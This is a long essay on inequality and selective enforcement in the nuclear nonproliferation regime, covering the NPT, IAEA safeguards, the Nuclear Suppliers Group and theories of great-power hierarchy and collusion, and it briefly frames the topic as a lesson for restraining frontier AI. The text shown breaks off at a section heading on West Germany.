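# Hierarchy and selective enforcement in the nuclear nonproliferation order, and what they imply for restraining frontier AI

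## The treaty, the suppliers and the states outside

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the central international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. Governments began signing it in July 1968, and it entered into force in 1970. It has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), so almost every country belongs. Other bodies do much of the daily work. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants. In the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), exporting states agree on conditions for nuclear sales. The UN Security Council can impose sanctions on a state that breaks the rules.

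By one measure, the nonproliferation order has done well. More than 30 states have explored acquiring nuclear weapons, according to *Durable institution under fire?*, an academic article on the treaty's prospects, and only nine have them today. The order is also unequal, because a few great powers wrote most of the rules, do most of the enforcing and sometimes excuse their friends.

### Two classes of member

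Article IX of the treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five states that meet this definition are the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China, which first tested in October 1964, a little over two years before the cutoff. Any other state joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state, so a country that first tested in 1974 or 1998 can join only by giving up its weapons.

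The treaty's cutoff date for nuclear-weapon states is very hard to change. Under Article VIII of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), an amendment needs the votes of a majority of all parties, including every nuclear-weapon state and every party then sitting on the IAEA's governing board. Any one of the five nuclear-weapon states can therefore block an amendment that would admit a sixth. An amendment that passes binds only the states that ratify it.

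Articles I to VI set out an exchange. The five promise not to hand nuclear weapons to anyone or help any non-nuclear-weapon state make them. The others promise not to make or acquire them, and to accept inspection of all their peaceful nuclear work. In return, Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits parties that are able to share equipment, materials and know-how to do so. Article V, now without practical effect, promised cheap access to the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which some engineers in 1968 still hoped to use to dig canals and harbours. Article VI commits every party, including the five, to negotiate in good faith towards an end to the arms race and towards nuclear disarmament.

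Some promises in this exchange are easier to check than others. Inspectors can verify whether a state's uranium matches its declarations. But Article VI sets no deadline and provides for no inspections or penalties, and a nuclear-weapon state can always maintain that it is still willing to negotiate.

Some governments disliked the treaty's terms from the start. When the UN General Assembly voted on it in 1968, Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against and 21 states abstained, according to the IAEA's bulletin that year. The abstainers included India, Brazil, Argentina and France, one of the five states the treaty favoured.

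A party may also withdraw under Article X if it decides that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. It must give the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice and name the events. No one has to approve its reasons. North Korea is the only state to have used the article. Iran's parliament put withdrawal on its agenda in October 2026, as Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?* reported, while the foreign ministry promised to honour the treaty for as long as Iran remained a party. The treaty came up for renewal after 25 years, and in 1995 the parties made it permanent.

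### Safeguards and the path to the Security Council

Safeguards are the accounting and inspection by which the IAEA tries to detect a state diverting nuclear material to weapons. Article III imposes them only on non-nuclear-weapon states, where they cover all nuclear material in peaceful use, whether or not the state has declared it. The five nuclear-weapon states admit inspectors to some of their civilian plants, but by voluntary agreement. One notable gap is that a non-nuclear-weapon state may withdraw material from routine inspection for a military purpose that the treaty does not forbid, such as fuel for a submarine's reactor, if it first informs the agency and makes an arrangement with it.

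Inspectors are unlikely ever to find a finished bomb. *IAEA safeguards* (Carlson 2022) explains that the drafters of the standard safeguards agreement therefore allowed the IAEA's Board of Governors to act when the agency cannot verify that there has been no diversion, a much lower bar than proof of diversion. Carlson, a safeguards specialist, argues that the Board still needs enough evidence to judge diversion more likely than not, and that it must take a plausible explanation from the state seriously. He notes that nobody has settled what "non-compliance" means, but he takes it to mean a material breach, one that violates something essential to the agreement's purpose. The Board has kept its flexibility, and Carlson worries that inconsistent findings could undermine the system's credibility.

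Article XII of the IAEA's 1956 Statute sets out how a finding of non-compliance reaches the Security Council. Inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board, a body of 35 member states. If the Board agrees, it calls on the state to remedy the non-compliance and reports the case to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. The agency itself can only cut off technical help, ask for the return of supplied materials and suspend a member's privileges. Heavier penalties have to come from the Council, whose five permanent members are also the five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear-armed. None of the five can block a finding alone at the Board, which decides such cases by simple majority, but each can veto penalties in the Council.

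By 2022, the IAEA had reported six states in this way. Carlson lists Iraq (1991), Romania (1992), North Korea (1993), Libya (2004), Iran (2006) and Syria (2011).

The IAEA Board has since reported Iran to the Security Council a second time. After the first report, in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and, when Iran did not, passed a succession of sanctions resolutions (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). The Board's next finding came on 12 June 2025, over uranium traces at sites that Iran had never declared. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the following day, and the United States soon joined in. Iran then kept inspectors out of the bombed sites, and its stock of highly enriched uranium (an estimated 440.9 kg before the attacks, enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further) went unaccounted for.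 The Board sent the case to the Council only on 9 September 2026, by a vote of 23 to 3 with eight abstentions (Murphy, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Russia, China and Niger voted against, and Murphy thought concrete action by the Council unlikely because Russia and China hold vetoes there.

The IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, took his request for access to the Council in person in October, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). The agency has also reported that it "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion", as quoted in The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. This wording nearly matches the condition in the standard safeguards agreement. The legal process had worked as its designers intended until it required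 agreement among the great powers.

### India's test and the suppliers' group

In May 1974 India, which had never signed the NPT, exploded what it called a peaceful nuclear device. Canada had supplied the reactor that produced the plutonium, and the United States had provided heavy water for India's programme. *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (National Security Archive, 2014) includes a conversation from that June in which Kissinger, then US Secretary of State, told Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy".

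India had not joined the NPT, so it had broken no obligation under it. But the treaty's rules for exporters had gaps. Article III makes safeguards a condition for selling nuclear material and equipment, but it does not mention technology, such as how to enrich uranium or separate plutonium from spent fuel. Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, describes another gap in the article. A buyer outside the treaty could accept safeguards on the plant it was importing and leave the rest of its programme uninspected. A committee of exporters already kept a list of goods that should trigger safeguards, but the list omitted enrichment and reprocessing technology. France, a major exporter, belonged to neither the committee nor the treaty, and other suppliers feared that it would take any sale they refused.

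Kissinger's advisers offered him a large, well-publicised conference or a quiet meeting of the most advanced nuclear industrial states, and he chose the quiet meeting. The group's founders were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Japan and Canada. French diplomats did not want to look like members of a "cartel" of nuclear haves, but Kissinger persuaded them by promising that the group would decide by consensus. Japan and West Germany would probably have stayed away if France had, so the promise was important, but it also limited the group to what its most reluctant member would accept. Canada wanted "full-scope" safeguards, which would require a buyer to open all its nuclear activities to inspection before it could buy anything. France objected, and the United States did not intervene.

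The guidelines the seven approved in autumn 1975 were therefore modest. They listed goods that required IAEA safeguards, called for restraint in selling the most sensitive technologies, and provided for consultation over awkward cases. George Vest, the American official who had helped found the group, judged that they closed many loopholes but could not stop a country from developing a weapons capability by itself. The group stopped meeting in 1978 because its members could not agree what to do next. It resumed only after the Gulf War of 1990–91 revealed how far Iraq's programme had gone, and then it did adopt full-scope safeguards.

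NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* puts the current membership at 48. The group's guidelines are not binding under international law, and each member implements them through its own export controls. Many countries outside the group also follow them, and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* calls them the global standard for nuclear exports. A country outside the group still faces the group's conditions when it buys a reactor.

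### The nine nuclear-armed states

| State | First test | Standing under the NPT |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | Nuclear-weapon state, party since 1970 |
| Russia (Soviet Union) | 1949 | Nuclear-weapon state, party since 1970 |
| Britain | 1952 | Nuclear-weapon state, party since 1970 |
| France | 1960 | Nuclear-weapon state, joined in 1992 |
| China | 1964 | Nuclear-weapon state, joined in 1992 |
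| Israel | None acknowledged | Never signed |
| India | 1974 | Never signed |
| Pakistan | 1998 | Never signed |
| North Korea | 2006 | Joined in 1985 as a non-nuclear-weapon state, announced its withdrawal in 2003 |

North Korea's legal position is murky, and the UN's figure of 191 parties still includes it. Israel, India and Pakistan are the holdout states, which never joined the treaty and built weapons outside it. (South Sudan, independent since 2011, has not joined either, but it has no nuclear programme.)

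Great powers have come to terms with each of the three holdouts in a different way. The National Security Archive notes that Kissinger acquiesced in Israel's programme. Israel has never admitted to having a weapon. India faced export restrictions for decades until 2008, when the NSG, at American urging, exempted it from the full-scope safeguards condition. The United States actively opposed Pakistan's programme in the 1970s but waived its sanctions in the 1980s, when American arms for the Afghan resistance travelled through Pakistan. It lifted later sanctions after September 2001, when it again needed Pakistani help in Afghanistan. The United States has shown no comparable indulgence to North Korea, an adversary.

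### Three kinds of inequality

Complaints about nuclear double standards tend to run together three things that have different causes and would need different cures.

Part of the inequality is written into the treaty. Five states may keep nuclear weapons, while the others may not and are the only ones that must accept inspections. Every government could read these terms before signing. Even an impartial enforcer would have to uphold them, so objections to them are objections to the treaty itself, and the remedy is disarmament under Article VI or a different treaty. Much of the criticism that *Durable institution under fire?* reports is of this kind, aimed at the exclusive club of five. The article usefully treats fairness and enforcement as separate conditions for a regime's survival.

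Unequal application, by contrast, means that two states face the same rule but get different treatment. The suppliers' condition of full-scope safeguards applied to India, Pakistan and Israel, but the NSG excused only India. This is usually called selective enforcement, which means responding differently to comparable breaches or refusals depending on who commits them. Whether two cases are comparable depends on the standard used. Many people object that Washington bombs Iran over a nuclear programme and protects Israel, which has the weapons. The two cases differ under treaty law, because Iran accepted safeguards and Israel never did. They are much closer when judged against a general American policy of stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, and the objection then has more force.

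States also differ in their power to make the rules, and they would even if every rule were uniform and every official impartial. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted most of the NPT, and each of the five nuclear-weapon states can veto an amendment to it. The IAEA's Statute reserves seats on the Board for the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology and for the leading member in any region not represented among those ten. The outgoing Board chooses all of these members. Seven exporters wrote the first supply guidelines for a market that covered most of the world.

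In practice the three reinforce one another. The UN Charter gives only the permanent members of the Security Council a veto, which is an inequality in the text. When one of them uses it to protect a friendly state from a penalty that others have suffered, the rules are also applied unequally.

The main dispute is about the exceptions that powerful states make for their friends. These may be a stable part of the order, which the great powers can keep making while everyone else continues to comply. Or they may weaken the order, as states that kept their promises watch others benefit from refusing to make any. The answer matters beyond the nuclear field, because governments that want to restrain frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time) would face the same temptation to excuse their allies. Diplomatic complaints are poor evidence either way. The NPT's 2026 review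 conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, and the parties' legal obligations did not change. To count as decay, a change would have to be more lasting, with states complying less, refusing new duties, or losing the will to enforce existing ones.

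## Hierarchy: authority, hegemony or domination

Whether favouring friendly states weakens the nonproliferation order depends partly on why weaker states obey it. A government that accepts the rules as legitimate may stop complying when it sees great powers bend them, while one that complies out of fear will continue as long as it is afraid.

A hierarchy is an order in which some states hold recognised or effective authority over what others may do. A stronger state stands above a weaker one only if it can settle some question for the weaker state, such as whether it may enrich uranium. The authority is recognised if the weaker state accepts the stronger one's right to decide, and merely effective if the weaker state gives way while denying that right. Authority can also be narrow. Washington has had a great deal of say over whether South Korea builds a bomb but very little over its schools.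 Limited hierarchies of this sort can exist within what scholars of international relations usually call anarchy, the absence of a government ruling over states.

### Great powers as managers

The Australian scholar Hedley Bull argued in *The Anarchical Society* (1977) that states form a society even without a ruler, because they share some rules and institutions, and he counted the great powers among those institutions. For Bull, a great power needs both strength and recognition from other states, which grant it special rights, such as a say in any question that affects the peace of the whole system, and expect it to take on special duties. Great powers earn this rank by keeping their own quarrels from ending in general war and by using their influence to contain conflicts among smaller states. Weaker states accept the inequality because they think they would be less safe without it.

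Bull also cautioned that great powers cannot spell out all their privileges without causing offence, because states insist that they are legally equal. He advised great powers to play down their rank, avoid causing conspicuous disorder, and satisfy some of the demands for just change. The NPT goes against part of this advice by explicitly defining the privileged class in its text.

Gerry Simpson, an international lawyer, uses the term "legalised hegemony" for privileges that great powers write into law with the consent of other states. In *Great Powers and Outlaw States* (2004), he traced the practice from the Congress of Vienna in 1815 to San Francisco in 1945, where smaller states attacked the great-power veto but signed the UN Charter anyway. Simpson distinguishes equality before the law from equality in making it, and a state can have the first without the second. For example, every party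 to the NPT joined by its own legal act, but the treaty gives five of them a permanent veto over amendments.

William Walker, a British scholar of nuclear politics, traces the problem to the nineteenth century, when industry and new technology greatly increased the harm that states could do to one another. The atomic bomb made the problem acute. Walker describes the response as two managed systems. Under managed deterrence, a few recognised states keep nuclear weapons to prevent war, and accept growing restraints on how they do so. Under managed abstinence, all other states give up the right to these weapons in return for security, economic and other benefits. The systems depend on each other because deterrence is easier to manage among five states than among thirty, and because some abstaining states rely on a nuclear-armed ally's protection. The disarmament promise in Article VI also made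 the arrangement easier to accept, since governments could treat their lower rank as temporary.

### Obedience in exchange for order

In *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2009), the American political scientist David Lake argued that hierarchy rests on a bargain in which a dominant state supplies order, such as protection from attack and secure trade, and subordinate states give up some freedom of action in exchange. In his account, subordinate states regard the dominant state's commands as rightful as long as they stay within the bargain. The hierarchy is deeper when the dominant state may rightfully give orders on more issues.

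Lake tried to measure American authority over other countries. He measured security authority by how many American troops a country hosts and whether it has allies that the United States does not share, and economic authority by how far its currency and trade depend on America. Countries under American security authority spent less of their income on defence and were more likely to join American-led wars, as one would expect if their governments believed the United States would protect them.

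The bargain also constrains the dominant state. A country strong enough to protect its subordinates can exploit them, so it has to limit itself in ways they can see. It has to punish disobedience too, or its commands will lose their authority. In the nuclear field, the exchange is clearest among allies. Japan goes without the bomb, and the United States promises to defend it, with nuclear weapons if necessary. Zambia also goes without the bomb, but it is much less clear what the United States gives it in return.

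### Domination and the charge of nuclear apartheid

In 1998, a few months after India's second round of nuclear tests, the Indian politician Jaswant Singh published an essay called *Against Nuclear Apartheid*. The phrase, which Indian critics of the treaty had already used, compares the NPT to South Africa's system of racial rule. On this view, the treaty divides countries into those that can be trusted with the bomb and those that cannot, and the division follows old lines of race and empire. China is one of the five nuclear-weapon states the treaty recognizes, which complicates the racial part of the charge. India's response was also less radical than its language, since it built weapons and sought acceptance from the states that already had them.

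Shampa Biswas, a political scientist who studies the legacy of colonialism, agreed that the global order is racially unequal, but argued that India's Hindu nationalist leaders used the complaint to rally support at home while excluding minorities themselves. In *Nuclear Desire* (2014), she blamed the nonproliferation regime for some of the bomb's appeal, because other governments will want a weapon that great powers guard as the mark of their rank. She also faulted the usual debate for dwelling on which states have nuclear weapons and neglecting the people harmed by their production and testing, such as uranium miners and communities near test sites.

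Craig and Ruzicka (2013), in *The Nonproliferation Complex*, direct the criticism at the agencies, think tanks, academic institutes and pressure groups that work against the spread of nuclear weapons, largely with money from Western governments and foundations. During the Cold War these organisations had no realistic hope of superpower disarmament, so they concentrated on stopping new nuclear states. Craig and Ruzicka think this was a sensible compromise then. But the Cold War was over by the treaty's 1995 renewal, when non-nuclear states could have threatened to let it lapse unless the five recognised nuclear states began to disarm. The "complex" instead backed permanent extension, which gave up that leverage. Craig and Ruzicka suspect this was partly because the organisations risked losing funding.

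Their account of domination rests on how much harder it is to threaten or invade a state that can hit back with a nuclear weapon. Great powers that keep the bomb from their opponents therefore preserve their own freedom to use force. Civilian technology that the NPT allows can also help a state build weapons, so a great power looking for a reason to attack can nearly always point to suspicious activity. Their main example is Iraq in 2003, although they accept that the war had other motives.

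This explains the position of Iraq or Iran better than that of Canada, which publicly led the campaign for permanent extension. Craig and Ruzicka reply that secure, advanced countries see nonproliferation as a public good and have no reason to resist it. That may well be true, but it would mean that Canada complies because it likes the results, much as Bull or Lake would expect.

### How Washington recruits members

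The most detailed evidence on why states join comes from *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022), in which the American political scientist Rebecca Davis Gibbons set out to explain why some governments accept nonproliferation agreements quickly while others take decades or refuse. She argues that governments accept because the United States asks them to, and that whether and how quickly they do so depends on how close they are to it. She defines a hegemon as a state that uses unmatched material power to create order in the international system, and says it usually writes "the first draft and finances the effort".

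Gibbons calls this closeness "embeddedness", meaning how far a state's interests and values match those of the American-led order. She sorts states into highly, moderately and weakly embedded ones, and antagonists. The United States can draw on four kinds of pressure, which Shaw (2022), in *Beyond Nonproliferation Hegemony*, illustrates:

- low-cost diplomacy, such as a message from an embassy
- high-cost diplomacy, such as a personal request from one national leader to another
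- positive inducements, such as help with civilian nuclear power
- coercion, such as a threat to withhold aid

A highly embedded state can be expected to join fairly soon after a polite request. Less embedded states can be expected to take longer and to need personal appeals or rewards. Antagonists can be expected to face threats, which often fail. If a method that takes little effort does not work, American officials can try one that takes more, though some presidents care more about doing so than others.

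Gibbons tested this on three agreements: the NPT, its permanent extension in 1995, and the Additional Protocol, a 1997 agreement that helps IAEA inspectors find undeclared nuclear work. She chose countries with varying political ties to the United States, from Japan, the closest, to Cuba, the most distant, and used American archives and interviews with officials to reconstruct each country's decisions.

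| Agreement | Japan | Indonesia | Egypt | Additional case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the NPT | 1976 | 1979 | 1981 | Cuba, 2002 |
| Permanent extension, 1995 | Persuaded | Not persuaded | Not persuaded | South Africa, persuaded |
| Additional Protocol | Accepted | Accepted | Refused | None |

The pattern is roughly what the theory predicts. Japan joined the NPT first and Cuba last, and of the three countries with a full set of cases, only Japan went along with Washington every time. But Japan took six years to ratify the treaty after signing it, and during that time the United States and Canada hinted that its supplies of nuclear technology might suffer if it did not ratify.

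The 1995 episode shows how the pressure worked on states with real grievances. Indonesia led a group of non-aligned countries that wanted concessions in return for extending the Nonproliferation Treaty permanently, including American agreement to a nuclear test ban treaty. The United States persuaded South Africa not to support Indonesia's demands, which split the group. The conference then extended the Nonproliferation Treaty without a vote, and Gibbons concludes that the non-nuclear states received no legally binding commitments in exchange.

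Gibbons also checked her explanation against others. States might join because their neighbours do, because the treaty seems fair, or because governments that want foreign trade and investment find membership useful. She found fairness a weak predictor, since many governments that complained the treaty was unfair joined anyway. *Slow but Successful US Promotion of the NPT* (Gibbons 2022) gives the other explanations more weight. The trade and investment explanation fits parts of the Japanese and Egyptian decisions, and security worries helped to delay Indonesia's.

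Some countries do not fit Gibbons's account at all. The review of the book in *Ethics & International Affairs*, *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2023), cites Israel, a holdout state with close ties to the United States, and South Korea, an ally that Washington threatened in the 1970s with the withdrawal of military support. Gibbons expects threats only against antagonists. Lake's bargain explains South Korea better, because a state that supplies protection can punish a subordinate by threatening to withdraw it.

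### Objections to Gibbons

In H-Diplo's *Roundtable Review 15-35* (Craig, Amadae and colleagues, 2024), four scholars reviewed the book and Gibbons replied to each. Nicholas Miller, who studies American nonproliferation policy, questioned her claim that coercion is rare. He saw a good deal of it in her evidence, including against friendly states. Even a personal request from an American president may carry an unspoken threat that relations will suffer. Gibbons largely conceded the point. If she were starting again, she wrote, she might distinguish public coercion, which Washington reserves for distant or hostile states, from private coercion, which it also uses on closer ones. Her concession means that a quiet, friendly accession is poor evidence that a state joined willingly, and it makes the domination account more plausible than the book first allowed.

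Miller also doubted Gibbons's claim that the regime weakens when a president neglects it. Gibbons had shown that Richard Nixon and Ronald Reagan pursued laxer policies in particular cases, but Miller wanted evidence that other countries then behaved differently, for instance that Reagan's tolerance of Pakistan's programme affected anyone else's compliance. Gibbons answered that Japan would probably have ratified sooner if Nixon and Kissinger had taken an interest, that other states were watching Japan, and that Indonesia might also have moved faster. She could show only that Reagan put Pakistan's and Iraq's programmes below other priorities. Her reply offers some evidence that American neglect slowed the treaty's growth, but none that tolerating Pakistan's programme made third countries less compliant.

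Other critics thought that Gibbons had given the United States too much credit. Michal Onderco, who has written a history of the 1995 extension, noted that she relied mainly on American documents, which are weaker evidence of how the target governments reasoned. European countries had done much of the persuading in 1995, and he saw the regime as the product of a broader consensus. Gibbons agreed. Stephen Herzog, who has also written with Gibbons, noted in his review of *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* that the Soviet Union brought its own allies into the NPT, as the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have argued. He also thought that she had defined security too narrowly. Egypt wanted American military aid and Japan received stronger American defence assurances, so security and closeness to Washington are hard to separate in either case.

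S.M. Amadae, a political theorist, objected that the United States asks many countries to give up nuclear weapons without promising to defend them, while it keeps the option of using its own first. She thought this showed that it was seeking a one-sided advantage. Gibbons replied that many supporters of a strong nonproliferation regime also want the United States to renounce first use, so supporting nonproliferation need not mean keeping that option. This reply addresses American strategy but not the unprotected states, which seem to get the least from the exchange Lake describes.

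The sharpest disagreement was with Tom Sauer, a Belgian scholar who has urged non-nuclear states to consider leaving the NPT. Sauer questioned whether the regime had succeeded at all, because four more states have acquired nuclear weapons since its creation. By his count, the United States had been unable or unwilling to stop seven of the nine other successful weapons programmes. Gibbons thought it better to compare the number of states that had acquired weapons with the far larger number that had explored the option. She also cited several statistical studies finding that the treaty reduces proliferation, and Miller noted that such studies find this even after accounting for the kinds of state that tend to join.

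### Cuba joins a treaty it calls discriminatory

Cuba, a member of the Non-Aligned Movement, stayed out of the NPT for more than three decades after voting against it. Soviet pressure did not bring it in, and in 1967 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, claimed that Cuba's participation was not his country's concern. In September 2002 Cuba's foreign minister, Felipe Pérez Roque, told the UN General Assembly that his country would join, but in the same speech he called the treaty discriminatory because it allowed a club of nuclear powers to exist without a concrete commitment to disarm.

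Gibbons attributes the change to fear. In May 2002 John Bolton, a senior State Department official, accused Cuba of having a biological weapons programme, without offering proof. The Bush administration was making similar accusations against Iraq. Cuba then joined several nonproliferation agreements at once and gave up an exemption that would have spared it most inspections. A former IAEA official told Gibbons that the country wanted to be as transparent as possible. Cuba also held civil defence drills over the following months.

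In the roundtable by Craig and colleagues, Sauer called this unproven. He pointed out that Cuba was short of energy and interested in nuclear power, that an American scientific commission that visited in October 2002 found no biological weapons programme, and that the United States had not yet invaded Iraq. Gibbons answered that governments almost never record that they gave in to an enemy, and that a lack of evidence had not prevented the invasion of Iraq.

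The evidence for her reading is circumstantial, but stronger than the evidence for the alternative. The commission arrived after Cuba had announced its decision, and an innocent government can still fear an attack. Cuba had also abandoned its half-built reactors at Juraguá in 2000, which makes a sudden need for nuclear trade less likely.

Lake's account fits Cuba least well. The United States had kept the island under an economic embargo for forty years and had provided it with nothing resembling order. Bull's and Simpson's accounts fit somewhat better, because Cuba accepted the legal inequality and protested against it in the same speech, much as smaller states had accepted the veto in 1945. But they do not explain why Cuba accepted it in 2002, and Cuba did not say in the speech that the five nuclear-weapon states deserved their rank.

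Domination partly explains when Cuba joined the treaty. Cuba had resisted far more direct American threats than Bolton's, including an American-backed invasion in 1961. But by 2002 Washington was preparing a war over weapons of mass destruction, and Cuba had no nuclear weapons programme to lose, so joining was an easy way to remove a pretext for attack. North Korea faced similar hostility that year but did have a programme, and it announced its withdrawal from the treaty a few months later. Threats seem to have worked on Cuba, which had little to give up.

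### When the leader breaks its own rules

If great powers hold their rank because they manage the system well, a single breach should do limited damage, because other states will judge whether the offender still manages it well. They should object most strongly when it neglects the duties that came with its privileges, and do so from inside the regime, because they still want the order it provides. The 1970s and 1980s fit this fairly well. Arms Control Association's *Building a Nuclear Order*, a review of Walker's work, describes a series of crises between 1973 and 1986, including India's test and the collapse of US–Soviet arms control talks. The order did not break down. The United States worked hard to tighten the rules of nuclear trade, and Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev surprised most observers by reviving arms control. More recently, states have also protested through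 law. In 2017 frustrated states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for everyone, and its members routinely describe it as a complement to the NPT.

On Lake's account, a state's reaction should depend on whether the leader has broken its bargain with that state. Japan can tolerate American hypocrisy towards Iran as long as it trusts the American promise to defend Japan. If it stopped trusting that promise, it would have reason to spend more on its own defence and to reconsider forgoing nuclear weapons, even if Washington had followed every article of the NPT. The first serious defections would then come from close allies, the states that Gibbons found easiest to recruit.

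The domination account predicts a long calm followed by rapid change. Craig and Ruzicka say that hypocrisy does no short-term damage while capable states feel safe. Their example is Barack Obama, who called for a world without nuclear weapons and soon afterwards agreed to an $85 billion modernisation of the American arsenal. No state left the NPT over it. But they believe that each such episode weakens the moral case against the bomb. If American power declined and advanced countries began to feel threatened, appeals to that case would fail, and Washington would have few options left except preventive war. This argument is hard to test because decades of good compliance are consistent with it. The political scientist Martha Finnemore, by contrast, treats some hypocrisy as a normal feature of leadership that a great power can manage.

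Gibbons falls between these positions. She found little evidence that promises of disarmament had won the NPT any members, yet she urged the five nuclear-weapon states to disarm further. Miller asked why disarmament should start to matter when it had not mattered before. Gibbons replied that frustration has grown since the Cold War and that a weaker United States will be less able to override it. She expects trouble to appear first when the regime needs new rules, because members that do not intend to leave can still refuse new obligations. Egypt already does this, remaining in the NPT but never having accepted the Additional Protocol.

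## Great-power collusion

Gibbons's account centres on one leading state, but the United States drafted most of the NPT with its main enemy, the Soviet Union. In the 1960s the two superpowers backed opposite sides in Vietnam and pointed large nuclear arsenals at each other, yet they negotiated a joint treaty text, and each then pressed its own allies to sign it. In February 1967 one allied leader, the West German chancellor Kurt Georg Kiesinger, complained publicly of "atomic complicity" between Washington and Moscow.

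Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Herzog cited against Gibbons, based a theory on this complicity in the *Journal of Politics* in 2015. They call it collusion, meaning cooperation between rival great powers to keep third states, including their own allies, from getting the bomb. The historian Elisabeth Roehrlich explains in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald 2017) that they chose the word because the superpowers reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and left other states to bear the burden.

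### Why coercion has to be rare and shared

Coe and Vaynman started from two older explanations of the treaty, neither of which explains enough on its own. In the "grand bargain" view, most states gave up the bomb in exchange for civilian nuclear help and a promise of disarmament, but a government that badly wants the bomb will not give it up for a research reactor. In the "cartel" view, the nuclear powers imposed the treaty to protect their monopoly, but two superpowers cannot bully more than a hundred countries at once.

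The bargain over civilian technology looks especially weak. Vaynman discusses Dane Swango's research on it in *The Origins of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2015). The United States was already helping other countries with nuclear power, and the treaty allowed it to keep helping those that did not join, so membership brought little extra. The help was also worth least to advanced industrial countries, the countries most able to build a bomb.

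Coe and Vaynman start from the premise that most governments would prefer that no new state gets the bomb than that every state does, so they will abstain if they expect their neighbours to abstain too. A few governments want the weapon whatever the others do. If they succeed, their neighbours lose confidence that others will abstain and start to reconsider, which could lead to much wider proliferation.

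The superpowers therefore have to stop the determined states, because only they have the means. This is unpleasant, since it can mean threatening to abandon an ally or blocking a friendly country's export contract. The superpowers can manage it only because the determined states are few. If twenty countries could build the bomb and two of them would do so regardless, the superpowers could manage to coerce those two but would have no hope of coercing all twenty.

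Each superpower polices its own allies only if the other does the same. If Washington restrains its allies while Moscow arms its own, Washington quarrels with its allies and also falls behind. Coe and Vaynman argue that widespread nonproliferation needs the coercion that the cartel view describes, and that this coercion is feasible only when most states comply voluntarily.

### When a deal is possible

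A small game, much simpler than Coe and Vaynman's model and with invented numbers, shows the conditions for such a deal. Each superpower has one client that will build a bomb unless its patron stops it. Four quantities matter to each superpower:

- *b*, the benefit of having a better-armed ally
- *a*, the trouble a nuclear-armed ally causes by acting independently
- *r*, the harm done when the rival's client gets the bomb
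- *c*, the cost of stopping its own client

A superpower that lets its client arm gains *b* − *a*, and one that stops its client loses *c*. Acting alone, it will let the client arm whenever *b* + *c* is greater than *a*. If both superpowers do this, each ends up with *b* − *a* − *r*. They would both be better off policing their clients if *a* + *r* is greater than *b* + *c*. A deal is needed, and worth making, when

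*a* < *b* + *c* < *a* + *r*.

With *b* = 4, *a* = 3, *r* = 3 and *c* = 1, the results are as follows, with the American result first:

| | Soviet Union stops its client | Soviet Union lets its client arm |
|---|---|---|
| **United States stops its client** | −1, −1 | −4, +1 |
| **United States lets its client arm** | +1, −4 | −2, −2 |

Joint policing of client states is a prisoner's dilemma for the superpowers. Each does better by letting its own client arm, whatever the other does, but both prefer joint policing to a world in which both clients have the bomb. The deal fails if they play only once. If new clients keep appearing, and one betrayal ends the deal for good, it can last as long as each superpower gives the next round at least two-thirds of the weight it gives the present one. Each must also be able to see what the other's clients are doing.

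The superpowers have a reason to make a deal only when *a*, the trouble that nuclear-armed allies cause, is middling. When it is low (*a* = 1), both superpowers prefer to let their clients arm, and when it is high (*a* = 6), each will stop its own client without a deal. Coe and Vaynman argue, in effect, that the NPT came in the 1960s because *a* had risen from a low value to a middling one.

In the 1950s both superpowers saw advantages in helping selected allies with their nuclear weapons programs. The United States shared weapons designs with Britain. The Soviet Union helped China build an enrichment plant and in 1957 promised it a sample bomb, but broke that promise in 1959. By the time China tested a bomb in 1964, it was openly hostile to Moscow. France tested in 1960 and left NATO's integrated military command in 1966. Coe and Vaynman argue that these experiences persuaded both superpowers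 that nuclear-armed allies were harder to control than they had assumed, and made them more willing to bear the burden of enforcement.

Roehrlich wonders how earlier cooperation fits this chronology. The superpowers worked together to create the IAEA in 1957 and agreed to a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, so their change of mind may have been more gradual than the theory suggests.

Coe and Vaynman also compiled a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the NPT or to comply with it. If the superpowers were colluding, both should have pressured such states, or at least neither should have protected a state that the other was pressuring. They report that the data support this. They conclude that the regime has substantially reduced proliferation, which earlier statistical studies had not found. One possible reason is that collusion also restrains countries outside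 the treaty, so comparing members with non-members misses part of its effect.

This evidence is limited because superpowers often apply pressure in private, so a lack of recorded pressure does not necessarily mean tolerance. In the reviews by Maddux and Macdonald, the historian Leopoldo Nuti also objects to sorting states into nuclear and non-nuclear. This division leaves out countries in between and makes it hard to explain why a superpower treated the same country differently at different times.

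### The bargain over West Germany

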